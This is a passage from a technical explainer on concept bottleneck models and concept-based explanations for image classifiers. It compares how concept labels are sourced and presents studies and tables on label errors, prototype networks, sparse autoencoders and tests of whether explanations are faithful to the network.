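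They then predicted classes from each model's scores in two ways. The ordinary label predictor learned how to turn scores into classes, while the oracle applied the true rule for turning concepts into classes. If a model swaps the names "red" and "blue", as in the goldfinch example, the ordinary label predictor learns to undo the swap, but the oracle gets every red or blue object wrong. A large gap between the two accuracies therefore means that the label predictor is compensating for scores that don't match their names.

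The first four rows of the table use true concept labels but different training pictures. The other four use the task's own pictures but different labels. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Ordinary label predictor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own pictures | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
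| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Out-of-domain pictures, such as abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 (label-free CBM) | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85 | 100 | 4 |

Task accuracy is almost perfect in every row, but when the concepts came from out-of-domain pictures, the oracle was right only 21% of the time. The concept predictor had been 98% accurate on those pictures, so testing on the borrowed dataset would not have revealed the problem. With VLG-CBM's scores, the oracle was barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time.

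VLG-CBM's 4% is compatible with its concept accuracy of 85%, because concept accuracy counts each concept separately, while the class depends on several concepts at once. Suppose the 36 classes come from four shapes, three colours and three textures. Each picture then has three of the ten concepts present and seven absent. A model that mistakes a red striped square for a red striped circle gets "square" and "circle" wrong but the other eight concepts right. If it makes one such mistake in every picture, its concept accuracy is 80% and the oracle is always wrong. A model that reports every concept as absent still gets 70% of the concepts right, although its scores carry no information about the object.

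Oracle accuracy can also be high when concept accuracy is low. Training on pictures whose objects all shared the concept gave a concept accuracy of only 70% but an oracle accuracy of 99%. One likely reason is that concept accuracy depends on a cut-off between "present" and "absent". Several red objects may produce a higher "red" score than one red object, so a cut-off learned from groups could be too high for single objects. The oracle can still find the right class if "red" scores higher than the other colours. This may also explain why DINOv3's labels led to worse concept accuracy than Grounding DINO's but much better oracle accuracy.

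The images partly caused these failures. Grounding DINO was trained on photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its many missed detections to the unfamiliar geometric shapes on white backgrounds. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but did much worse on other concepts. The 4% figure therefore shows how badly borrowed labels can fail without affecting task accuracy, but it does not estimate how well they work on photographs.

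### When the borrowed pictures look different

A concept can keep its meaning while the pictures that show it change, which statisticians call covariate shift. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known result to limit how much harm this can do:

J_task ≤ J_aux + ½ d + Ω + λ.

J_task is the average gap between the concept scores and the true concepts on the task's pictures, and J_aux is the same gap on the borrowed pictures. The divergence d measures how different the two sets of pictures are. Ω accounts for the limited number of pictures, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single concept predictor could achieve on both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that λ is close to zero if the concept means the same thing in both sets. Ω is constant for datasets of equal size, so d is the main warning sign.

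To estimate d, they train a simple classifier to tell from the network's internal values which set a picture came from. If its error rate is ε, then d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε). At an error rate of 50%, the classifier is only guessing, so d is 0 and the bound adds nothing for the shift. At 25%, d is 1, and the average concept error could be 0.5 higher on the task than on the borrowed pictures. If the sets are so easy to tell apart that the classifier never makes a mistake, the bound guarantees nothing, because it allows an increase of 1, the largest possible error for a score between 0 and 1.

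It may still help a developer choose between datasets, because estimating d doesn't require concept labels for the task. On Elements, the estimates correlated with the actual loss of concept accuracy between datasets at above 0.9. Comparing the bird photographs with Broden, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, gave a correlation above 0.85, but with two datasets this rests on only four pairings. That comparison also matched "upperparts" in the bird data with "body" in Broden, which are not quite the same concept, so λ may not be negligible there.

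Earlier work had shown that the choice of dataset affects explanations. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier with two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. At least one of these explanations must therefore be a poor account of how the classifier recognises a hockey arena.

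Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the directions learned from ADE20k and Pascal for 32 concepts. The directions identified their concepts fairly well within their own datasets, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between a concept's two directions was only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They suspect that differences between the datasets are the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones.

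However, concepts with different directions may still have the same meaning. In the Elements experiment, the directions from the model trained with 25% random label errors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the reference directions, yet the model's concept accuracy was 98%. A network with many internal values can apparently separate the same pictures along very different directions. Testing each concept predictor on the other dataset's labelled pictures would be more informative than comparing directions.

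### Which label errors cancel out

Labels written by a model avoid covariate shift because the concept predictor learns from the task's own photographs, but the labels may be wrong. The damage from these errors depends on their pattern as well as their number.

Suppose we have 100 photographs, 50 with water and 50 without. Boats appear in 20 of the photographs with water and, on trailers, in 10 of those without. Suppose also that the concept predictor's only input is whether a photograph contains water. Trained on correct labels, it learns a "boat" score of 0.4 for photographs with water and 0.2 for the rest.

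One labelling model marks a boat in every water photograph and labels the other photographs correctly. It makes 30 errors, and the concept predictor's boat score for water photographs rises from 0.4 to 1. Another model also makes 30 errors, but in the water photographs it misses 10 boats and marks 10 that aren't there, and in the others it misses 5 and wrongly marks 5. The number of "boat" labels in each group stays the same, so the concept predictor still learns a score of 0.4 for water photographs and 0.2 for the others.

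Schmalwasser and colleagues turn this into a general condition for linear concept predictors with the usual losses. Write c̃ for the label that the model assigned, c for the true label and a_j for one of the network's internal values. Training on the assigned labels gives the same result as training on the true ones if

average of (c̃ − c) · a_j = 0

for every j. In the example, let a_j be 1 for photographs with water and 0 for the others. The first labelling model gives an average of 30/100 = 0.3. For the second model, the false boats and the missed boats cancel, and the average is 0.

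Random flips don't cancel out completely, because they can only remove a concept that is present or add one that is absent. If 25% of the labels are flipped, photographs with boats have an average label of 0.75 and those without have 0.25. The scores move towards 0.5 but stay on the correct side of it. On Elements, the concept predictor trained on such labels agreed with 75% of the noisy labels and 98% of the true ones, which suggests that it learned the concepts and not the errors.

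Schmalwasser and colleagues looked for systematic errors by correlating the label errors for each concept with each of the network's internal values. Randomly flipped labels produced almost no correlation. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated significantly with many internal values, both on Elements and on the bird photographs.

This test can show that errors are systematic, but it is less useful for choosing a labelling model. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues rank Grounding DINO first on this measure. The oracle results reverse that ranking, at 4%, 54% and 78% respectively. An average correlation doesn't show how large the errors are or whether they affect nearly every picture. The test also requires true concept labels for at least a sample of the pictures, which the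 developer was trying to avoid collecting.

Random errors can do serious damage too. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped concept labels in the bird data before training CBMs on it. Task accuracy fell by 16.6 points with 10% of the labels flipped, and from 74.3% to 4.0% with 40% flipped. Concept accuracy was still 85.4% at the 40% level. VLG-CBM and the oracle produced almost the same combination of accuracies on Elements.

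The errors were again concentrated in a minority of concepts, which the average did not show. Accuracy fell to 39.6% for about 23% of the concepts but stayed at 98.6% for the rest. The vulnerable concepts were also the important ones, and included all five with the largest weights in 189 of the 200 species. Even correcting every concept score by hand raised task accuracy only to 53.1%, so the wrong labels had also harmed the label predictor.

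Two differences from the Elements experiment may explain why the errors did not average out. The bird data have only about 24 training photographs per species, which leaves few correct labels to offset the wrong ones when 40% are flipped. Park and colleagues also trained a whole image network, which can memorise individual labels more easily than a linear layer on a frozen network.

### Model-written labels on photographs

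Tests on photographs confirm that labelling models make systematic errors on familiar material too. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether CLIP's concept scores depend on the concept or on the class that usually has it. For a concept such as "dome", it compares three groups of pictures: buildings in a style that usually has domes, with a dome visible; buildings in the same style with no dome visible; and buildings in a style without domes. It does the same with parts of birds and of ImageNet objects.

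| Pictures | Usual class, concept present | Usual class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often pictures without the concept scored higher than pictures of the same class with it. Scores unrelated to whether the concept was present would fail about half the time, as CLIP's did on birds. Changing the class affected scores much more than removing the concept. On ImageNet, the average score fell by 4.36 points when the class changed, but by only 0.17 when the concept was removed within its usual class. A concept predictor trained on such scores would learn to detect whether a picture belongs to a class that usually has a dome, much as the bird classifiers learned what is typical of each species.

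Label quality also depends on the labelling model and the subject. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA (a model that answers questions about images) with existing human labels. For attributes of celebrity faces, such as hair colour and glasses, LLaVA did best. Its labels were right 69% of the time (precision), and it recovered 67% of the human labels (recall).

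Grounding DINO did far better on birds, with 97% precision and 90% recall, but this may be misleading. If Debole and colleagues kept VLG-CBM's usual class-by-class search and used the species lists as human labels, the detector could not report an attribute from another species' list. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different detector, OWLv2, but restricts its search in the same way.

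Poor concept labels often did not reduce task accuracy. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of CBM to predict a celebrity's gender from their face, whether a skin lesion was malignant, and a bird's species. Within each task, every kind of CBM used the same concepts. The table gives the F1 score for the task and the average ROC-AUC for the concepts.

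| Source of concept labels | Faces: task | Faces: concepts | Lesions: task | Lesions: concepts | Birds: task | Birds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all training pictures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| People, 340 pictures, with CLIP's vectors | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

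On birds, the label-free CBM almost matched the task score of the CBM with full human labels, although its concept scores were slightly worse than chance. On faces, it had the best task score but much weaker concepts. Its task and concept scores were both clearly worse only on skin lesions, so a developer who looked at just the task score would miss the problem on birds and faces.

The method in the last row is a compromise. People label the concepts in a few hundred pictures, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the concepts in a new picture from the labelled pictures with the closest CLIP vectors. CLIP is used to measure how similar pictures are, but not to determine whether a concept is present. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps decide which concepts people should label next. An ordinary CBM trained on 340 labelled pictures reached a concept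 ROC-AUC of 0.81 on faces, 0.80 on lesions and 0.84 on birds. Most of the improvement on faces therefore came from the human labels, while CLIP's vectors helped more on lesions and birds.

The labelling models in these comparisons are also fairly small or old. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) tested a newer method, TagLLM, for labelling objects in everyday photographs. On two large collections, classifiers trained on its labels came within about 0.5% and 1.4% of the mean average precision of those trained on human labels. The best earlier method had left gaps of 2.5% and 3.7%. This is good evidence that newer models can replace people for labelling common objects. It is weaker evidence for attributes such as the colour of a bird's crown, and the labels for a few concepts could still be systematically wrong even if the average gap is small.

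### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Concept scores can be poor even when the right pictures are correctly labelled, because some concepts are hard to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect Broden's concepts from a network's internal values and compared them with a classifier for 365 kinds of scene. They measured both by normalised average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks pictures with a concept above those without it, and which adjusts for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird data, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

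Ramaswamy and colleagues compared ten scenes with the concepts used to explain them, and every scene had at least one concept in its explanation that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For example, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while all the concepts in its explanation scored lower: 39.9% for "toilet", 18.8% for "shower", 12.6% for "countertop", 11.1% for "bathtub" and 9.6% for "screen door". A network that can hardly detect bathtubs is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by them. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

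This requirement may be too strict, because several weak clues can together provide strong evidence. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms from features that are individually harder to detect than the room. But the explanation would then have to present these features as weak evidence that counts only in combination. A user who reads "bathroom, because of the bathtub" would reasonably expect the photograph to contain a bathtub, and a score this unreliable doesn't reliably show that it does.

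## Concepts that the model discovers for itself

A developer who can't afford human concept labels and doesn't trust a labelling model can instead train a classifier without concept labels. The network then forms its own internal categories, called latent concepts, which somebody names afterwards. These concepts have no predefined names to check them against, but we can still check whether each one responds to a single recognisable thing, whether the model's answer depends on it, and whether the name added later fits.

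### Accuracy without concept labels

Hong and colleagues trained the Concept-Centric Transformer on the bird photographs with and without concept labels. It classified 91.2% of the birds correctly with labels and 90.9% without, a difference within the margin of error. The accuracy of the older Concept Transformer fell from 86.4% to 75.4% when trained without labels. On the first 200 classes of ImageNet, which has no concept labels, the newer model reached 83.7%, compared with 83.3% for its image network without any concept layer. The older model reached 27.0%.

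The newer model replaces concept labels with a sparsity loss, the average of −a log a over all its attention weights a. This loss is low when the attention falls on few concepts. With four concepts, the −a log a terms add up to 0.17 for weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and to 1.39 for four equal weights. The loss is the same whichever concept gets the 0.97, and it doesn't depend on whether similar birds activate the same concept. It therefore makes explanations shorter but doesn't give the concepts a meaning.

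Hong and colleagues present pictures of where each concept's attention falls as evidence that the concepts are meaningful. One bird concept highlights the beak and upper torso, another the beak, eyes and tail, and a third the whole body. On ImageNet, one concept outlines hens by highlighting the background around them. The pictures suggest that attention often follows objects and their parts, but they don't show the concepts used by the models that reached 90.9% and 83.7%. They come from smaller models trained separately, with 20 concepts for 50 bird species and 10 concepts for 20 ImageNet classes.

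An attention picture also shows only where a concept responds, not what it responds to. If the attention covers the beak, the concept could be "curved beak", "yellow beak" or "bird facing left". A concept that covers the beak, eyes and tail is hard to name at all. A stronger test would be to choose a name, use it to predict which new photographs will activate the concept, and check the predictions.

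### "This looks like that"

Part-prototype networks use pictures instead of names. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet. It explains its answer by pairing parts of the new photograph with parts of training photographs that it considers similar. It classifies a bird in four steps:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors.
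2. The model compares each vector z with its prototypes, which are learned vectors, ten for each species. The similarity to prototype p is log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)), where the small constant ε keeps the result finite.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps the highest similarity anywhere in the grid.
4. A linear label predictor adds up these scores. At first, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species.

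During training, the loss pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the correct species and pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other species. The model then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype can be shown as a patch of a real photograph.

In one example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of its own species and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow. If we ignore ε, the squared distances are about 0.020 and 0.31, so the second is roughly 16 times the first.

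The answer depends only on these scores, as in a plain CBM, so the explanation is faithful to the computation. But the user has to work out what the pictures have in common. A patch with a sparrow's head shows a shape, a pattern of stripes, several colours and particular lighting, and any of them could have produced the score. The score may even depend on something outside the patch, because one vector in the grid can depend on much of the photograph.

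### Whether people see the same similarity

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) argues that people can understand these explanations only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would. It found cases where the network scored patches as similar but a person would not, and the reverse.

In the first experiment, they took a photograph in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a head prototype to the bird's head. They then changed some pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice, until the network matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach with an even higher similarity, while still naming the right species.

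In the second, they heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. When they replaced compressed test photographs with the originals, which look nearly the same to people, the similarity scores fell sharply. The network had apparently learned to use traces of compression as evidence of the species, and its explanations did not reveal this.

The second result is more worrying because pictures of different classes often come from different sources, whereas ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to mislead a network. A medical network could learn to recognise a scanner in the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues made ProtoPNet more robust through training, but this somewhat reduced its accuracy.

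*HIVE* (2021) tested whether the matched patches help people judge a model's answers. Fifty participants saw a bird photograph with ProtoPNet's evidence for four unnamed species and had to choose the right one. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though the test included only photographs that the model had classified correctly. Another group saw one answer at a time and believed 53.6% of the wrong ones.

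*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in HIVE had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and couldn't see the model's similarity scores. The first objection doesn't apply to the task of choosing between four species, but seeing the scores might have made that task easier.

Showing more examples of each prototype also helps. In a user study in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw a single patch per prototype scored 51.5%, which was not significantly better than guessing, while those who saw several scored 62.1%. If all the patches show striped heads of different colours, a user can infer that the stripes matter and the colour doesn't. But *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, still considers the gap between human and model judgements of similarity unresolved. In one of its examples, a prototype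 model gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that may look quite different to a person.

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested the match more directly in *DisParQ*. Their model learns 1,024 prototypes without class labels or text, uses at most 16 for each picture and assigns every location to exactly one of them. They asked 120 people which of four regions in a new picture matched a prototype. People chose the model's region 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net, an earlier prototype network, and 53% for CFM, which finds its concepts with a language-aligned network. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the part, they recognised it in about 59% of cases for DisParQ, 47% for PIP-Net and 37% for CFM.

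This is clear progress, but the test only covers which part a prototype stands for. DisParQ also stores a code for how each part looks, such as the type of wheel, and removing these codes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. The codes therefore hold much of the information that separates the classes, and people's agreement on where a wheel is doesn't show whether they would understand its code.

### Finding directions in a trained network

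A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts in a network that somebody has already trained. It takes the network's internal values a for one picture, turns them into a longer list h of unit activations, and tries to rebuild a from h:

h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + b_E) and â = W_D h + b.

The matrices W_E and W_D and the offsets b and b_E are learned. Each active unit adds its own fixed direction, a column of W_D, to the reconstruction â. Training minimises the average of

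‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j |h_j|,

so the reconstruction should be close and the activations small.

Ignoring the offsets, suppose a picture has the internal values (3, 4). Two units with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild these values with activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. A single unit with the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs an activation of only 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is lower for the single unit. If many pictures have internal values along this direction, the autoencoder will tend to learn a separate unit for it.

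These pictures may all show stripes, or they may share a background, a watermark or a mixture of features with no English name. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that sparsity doesn't guarantee units that people can interpret, although it found many that they could.

DiscoverThenName names each unit with the closest of the 20,000 most common English words, as measured by CLIP, so a unit gets a name even when no word fits. In the paper's user study, people thought a unit's top pictures had less in common when the unit matched its word less closely. A poor match is therefore a useful warning that the unit may be incoherent as well as badly named.

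### Extract, name, annotate, retrain

De Santis and colleagues, who exposed the "bird pizza" problem, build a Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM) in four steps, starting with a sparse autoencoder.

1. *Extract.* They train a sparse autoencoder on the internal values of an ordinary classifier and discard units that hardly ever respond, as long as this barely affects the classifier's predictions.
2. *Name.* The multimodal language model GPT-4.1 sees ten pictures that strongly activate a unit, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. It proposes a short description, which must not be a class name. Units with nearly identical descriptions are merged.
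3. *Annotate.* GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 pictures per concept as showing it or not. Half of them activate the unit and half don't.
4. *Retrain.* A new concept predictor learns from these labels, and a sparse linear label predictor learns the classes from its scores.

The third step is needed because, as De Santis and colleagues put it, "a concept name is only a hypothesis" about what a unit does. They don't use the autoencoder's units in the final model. If GPT-4.1 calls a unit "striped wing" but the unit responds to twigs, the new concept predictor can still learn striped wings from the labels.

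That makes the scores more likely to match their names, but less closely tied to the original classifier, which may never have used striped wings. M-CBM's explanations describe the new model and may not describe the original. The labels may also depend on more than the names, because GPT-4.1 saw the unit's 25 strongest pictures while labelling. If those pictures all contained twigs, the twigs could have influenced its answers.

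The table gives accuracy when, on average, five concepts supply 95% of the contributions to a class score. The last two columns give the ROC-AUC of M-CBM's concept scores, measured against GPT-4.1's labels for test images.

| Dataset | Original classifier (%) | M-CBM (%) | Label-free CBM (%) | M-CBM concepts, average | Worst tenth of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7 | 73.7 | 58.1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
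| Skin lesions | 79.4 | 72.8 | 61.4 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 72.2 | 62.2 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

M-CBM is three to seven points less accurate than the original classifier but far more accurate than the label-free CBM at the same limit. Its concept scores are also much better than those of the fully annotated VLG-CBM, which averaged 0.62 on the birds. This supports the idea that a network's own concepts are easier to predict from its internal values than concepts proposed by a language model.

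De Santis and colleagues warn that GPT-4.1's labels are not ground truth, so a high ROC-AUC shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable. The choice of pictures may also inflate the scores. For common concepts, the activating half of the pictures came from the strongest 5% of activations, so the labelled set has few borderline cases. A concept predictor that separates very stripy wings from plain ones could score well and still fail on faint stripes.

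Some names are probably wrong as well. M-CBM's minor concepts for ordinary moles include several that refer to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that the naming step highlighted the skin around the mole and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted it. More broadly, they note that there is no systematic way to tell whether a CBM has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation.

### Can the explanation reproduce the answer?

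Many other methods discover concepts to explain an existing classifier without replacing it. They present a few directions in its activations, each with an importance score, but the classifier still computes its answer as before. The explanation can therefore misrepresent the computation even if every concept has a good name.

Rebuilding the internal values accurately isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose a network's internal values for a picture are (10, 1), and it answers "rabbit" whenever the second value is above 0.5. An explanation that keeps only the first value rebuilds the list as (10, 0). The squared error is about 1% of the list's squared length, but the network no longer answers "rabbit". In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found this problem with CRAFT, a widely used discovery method. They took pictures of trains that a network had classified correctly and replaced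 the internal values with CRAFT's reconstructions. The network then recognised only 40% of the trains.

The new method penalises changes in the predictions as well as reconstruction errors, which can lead to a different explanation. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while the new method ranked the fur on the body first. A person finding the head more convincing would not be evidence that the network relied on it.

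In 2026, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, proposed a stricter test, in which a simple stand-in for the network, called a surrogate, has to compute the answer from the explanation alone. It multiplies each concept's score by its stated importance and adds up the results:

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik s_ik,

where s_ik is the score of concept k in the explanation for class i, and α_ik is its importance. This is meant to be the sum that a reader of the explanation would do. The test turns the totals into probabilities and compares them with the network's own, and the error is half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. It ranges from 0 to 1.

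Earlier tests used more complicated surrogates, and Kumar and Ahuja show that these can mislead. One test ignored the concepts' importances, so it gave a perfect score to an explanation with random importances. Another trained a small neural network with about a million parameters to rebuild the internal values from the concepts. In one version, it reproduced the original network's top class for 97.6% of pictures when both the concepts and their importances were random, but for only 9.0% when the explanation was an exact copy of the last layer. As with the random concepts in CBMs, a flexible enough predictor can recover the answer from meaningless scores.

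They then used the linear surrogate to compare seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class, on a network that sorts photographs of objects into about a hundred classes. The first and last rows of the table are controls. Rank correlation measures how well the surrogate reproduces the network's ordering of all the classes.

| Explanation | Error | Same top class as the network (%) | Rank correlation |
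|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the last layer | 0.000 | 100 | 1.000 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 1.3 | 0.00 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the network. CRAFT's error is almost the same as that of a random explanation, and even the sparse autoencoder has a considerable error.

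The error column makes some methods look worse than they are, because it also depends on the scale of the totals. In the goldfinch example, totals of 3.6 and 0.8 give goldfinch a probability of 94%. If an explanation made every importance ten times too small, the totals would be 0.36 and 0.08, and the probability would be 57%. The error would be 0.37, even though the concepts' relative weights were right. Scale may account for part of CRAFT's error, since its surrogate usually has the same top class as the network. But a common scale factor doesn't affect rank correlation, and CRAFT's rank correlation is close to zero, so its explanations also reveal little about how the network ranks the other classes.

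Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most of the methods do badly because they find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class. Concepts found in pictures of crows may produce arbitrary scores on a picture of a goldfinch, but the surrogate relies on those scores to give "crow" a low total. Sparse autoencoders use one set of concepts for all classes, which probably helps them. The test covers only concepts in a network's last layer, after which the remaining computation is linear, and it doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts.

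### Building the concepts into the network

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) needs no surrogate because it makes the discovered concepts part of the classifier. It inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers of a trained network and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can't affect the answer. On ImageNet, this lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

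The other layers also have a special form, called B-cos, which makes it possible to trace the numbers through them. A B-cos unit with a weight vector w of length 1 turns its input x into

(w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

where B is a fixed number above 1. For any particular picture, the cosine is just a number, so the unit multiplies each input by a known factor and adds up the results. A stack of such layers does the same. FaCT can therefore split the total for a class exactly into contributions from concepts, and split each concept's activation exactly into contributions from pixels. In one picture of a school bus, a concept for yellow supplies 4.3% of the total for "school bus".

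Exact contributions don't always show what would happen if an input changed. With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the first input contributes all of it. Setting the second input to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the second input was lowering the output even though its contribution was zero.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also deleted concepts in order of their contributions. Accuracy fell faster than when they used other measures of importance, so the contributions help identify what the network depends on. Kumar and Ahuja consider such deletion tests unreliable, because they can produce internal values that never occur in normal use. In one middle layer, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy fall sharply. The network depends heavily on these concepts, but they contribute to every decision, so they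 can hardly explain why it chose one class over another.

People also found FaCT's concepts easier to interpret than the units of the same kind of network without an autoencoder. In a study with 38 volunteers, highlighting the pixels behind a concept raised the ratings of some hard-to-interpret concepts from early layers by about half a point out of five. These ratings measure only whether people could see a meaning in the pictures, not whether different people saw the same meaning or whether it predicts how the concept responds to new pictures.

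### An exact contribution with the wrong name

FaCT doesn't need names for its concepts, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried adding them automatically. They used a method that compares how strongly a concept responds to a set of pictures with how strongly CLIP matches a word to the same pictures. Their test case was a photograph of basketball that the network had classified as volleyball. Four concepts contributed to both the basketball and volleyball answers, and the researchers described them as a ball, jerseys, a person with a shirt, and limbs. The automatic names were "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible", even though the researchers had picked the best of three suggestions for each.

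As with the exchanged names in the goldfinch example, changing the "rugby" concept's name to "person with a shirt" wouldn't change its contribution to "volleyball". But a user who reads "rugby" will look for the cause of the mistake in the wrong place. The surrogate test wouldn't reveal the problem, because its sum doesn't include the names.

The researchers' own description is also a hypothesis. They based it on the pictures that activate the concept most, and if these show rugby players in shirts, both names fit. To choose between them, we would need pictures that show each thing without the other, such as shirts in a shop window and a rugby ball on an empty pitch. If the concept responds to the shirts but not the ball, "shirt" is the better name. If it responds to neither, both names are too broad.

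M-CBM would train a new concept to fit the name "rugby" and lose the concept the original network used. FaCT keeps the original concept and its exact contribution, but the user has to work out what the concept means.
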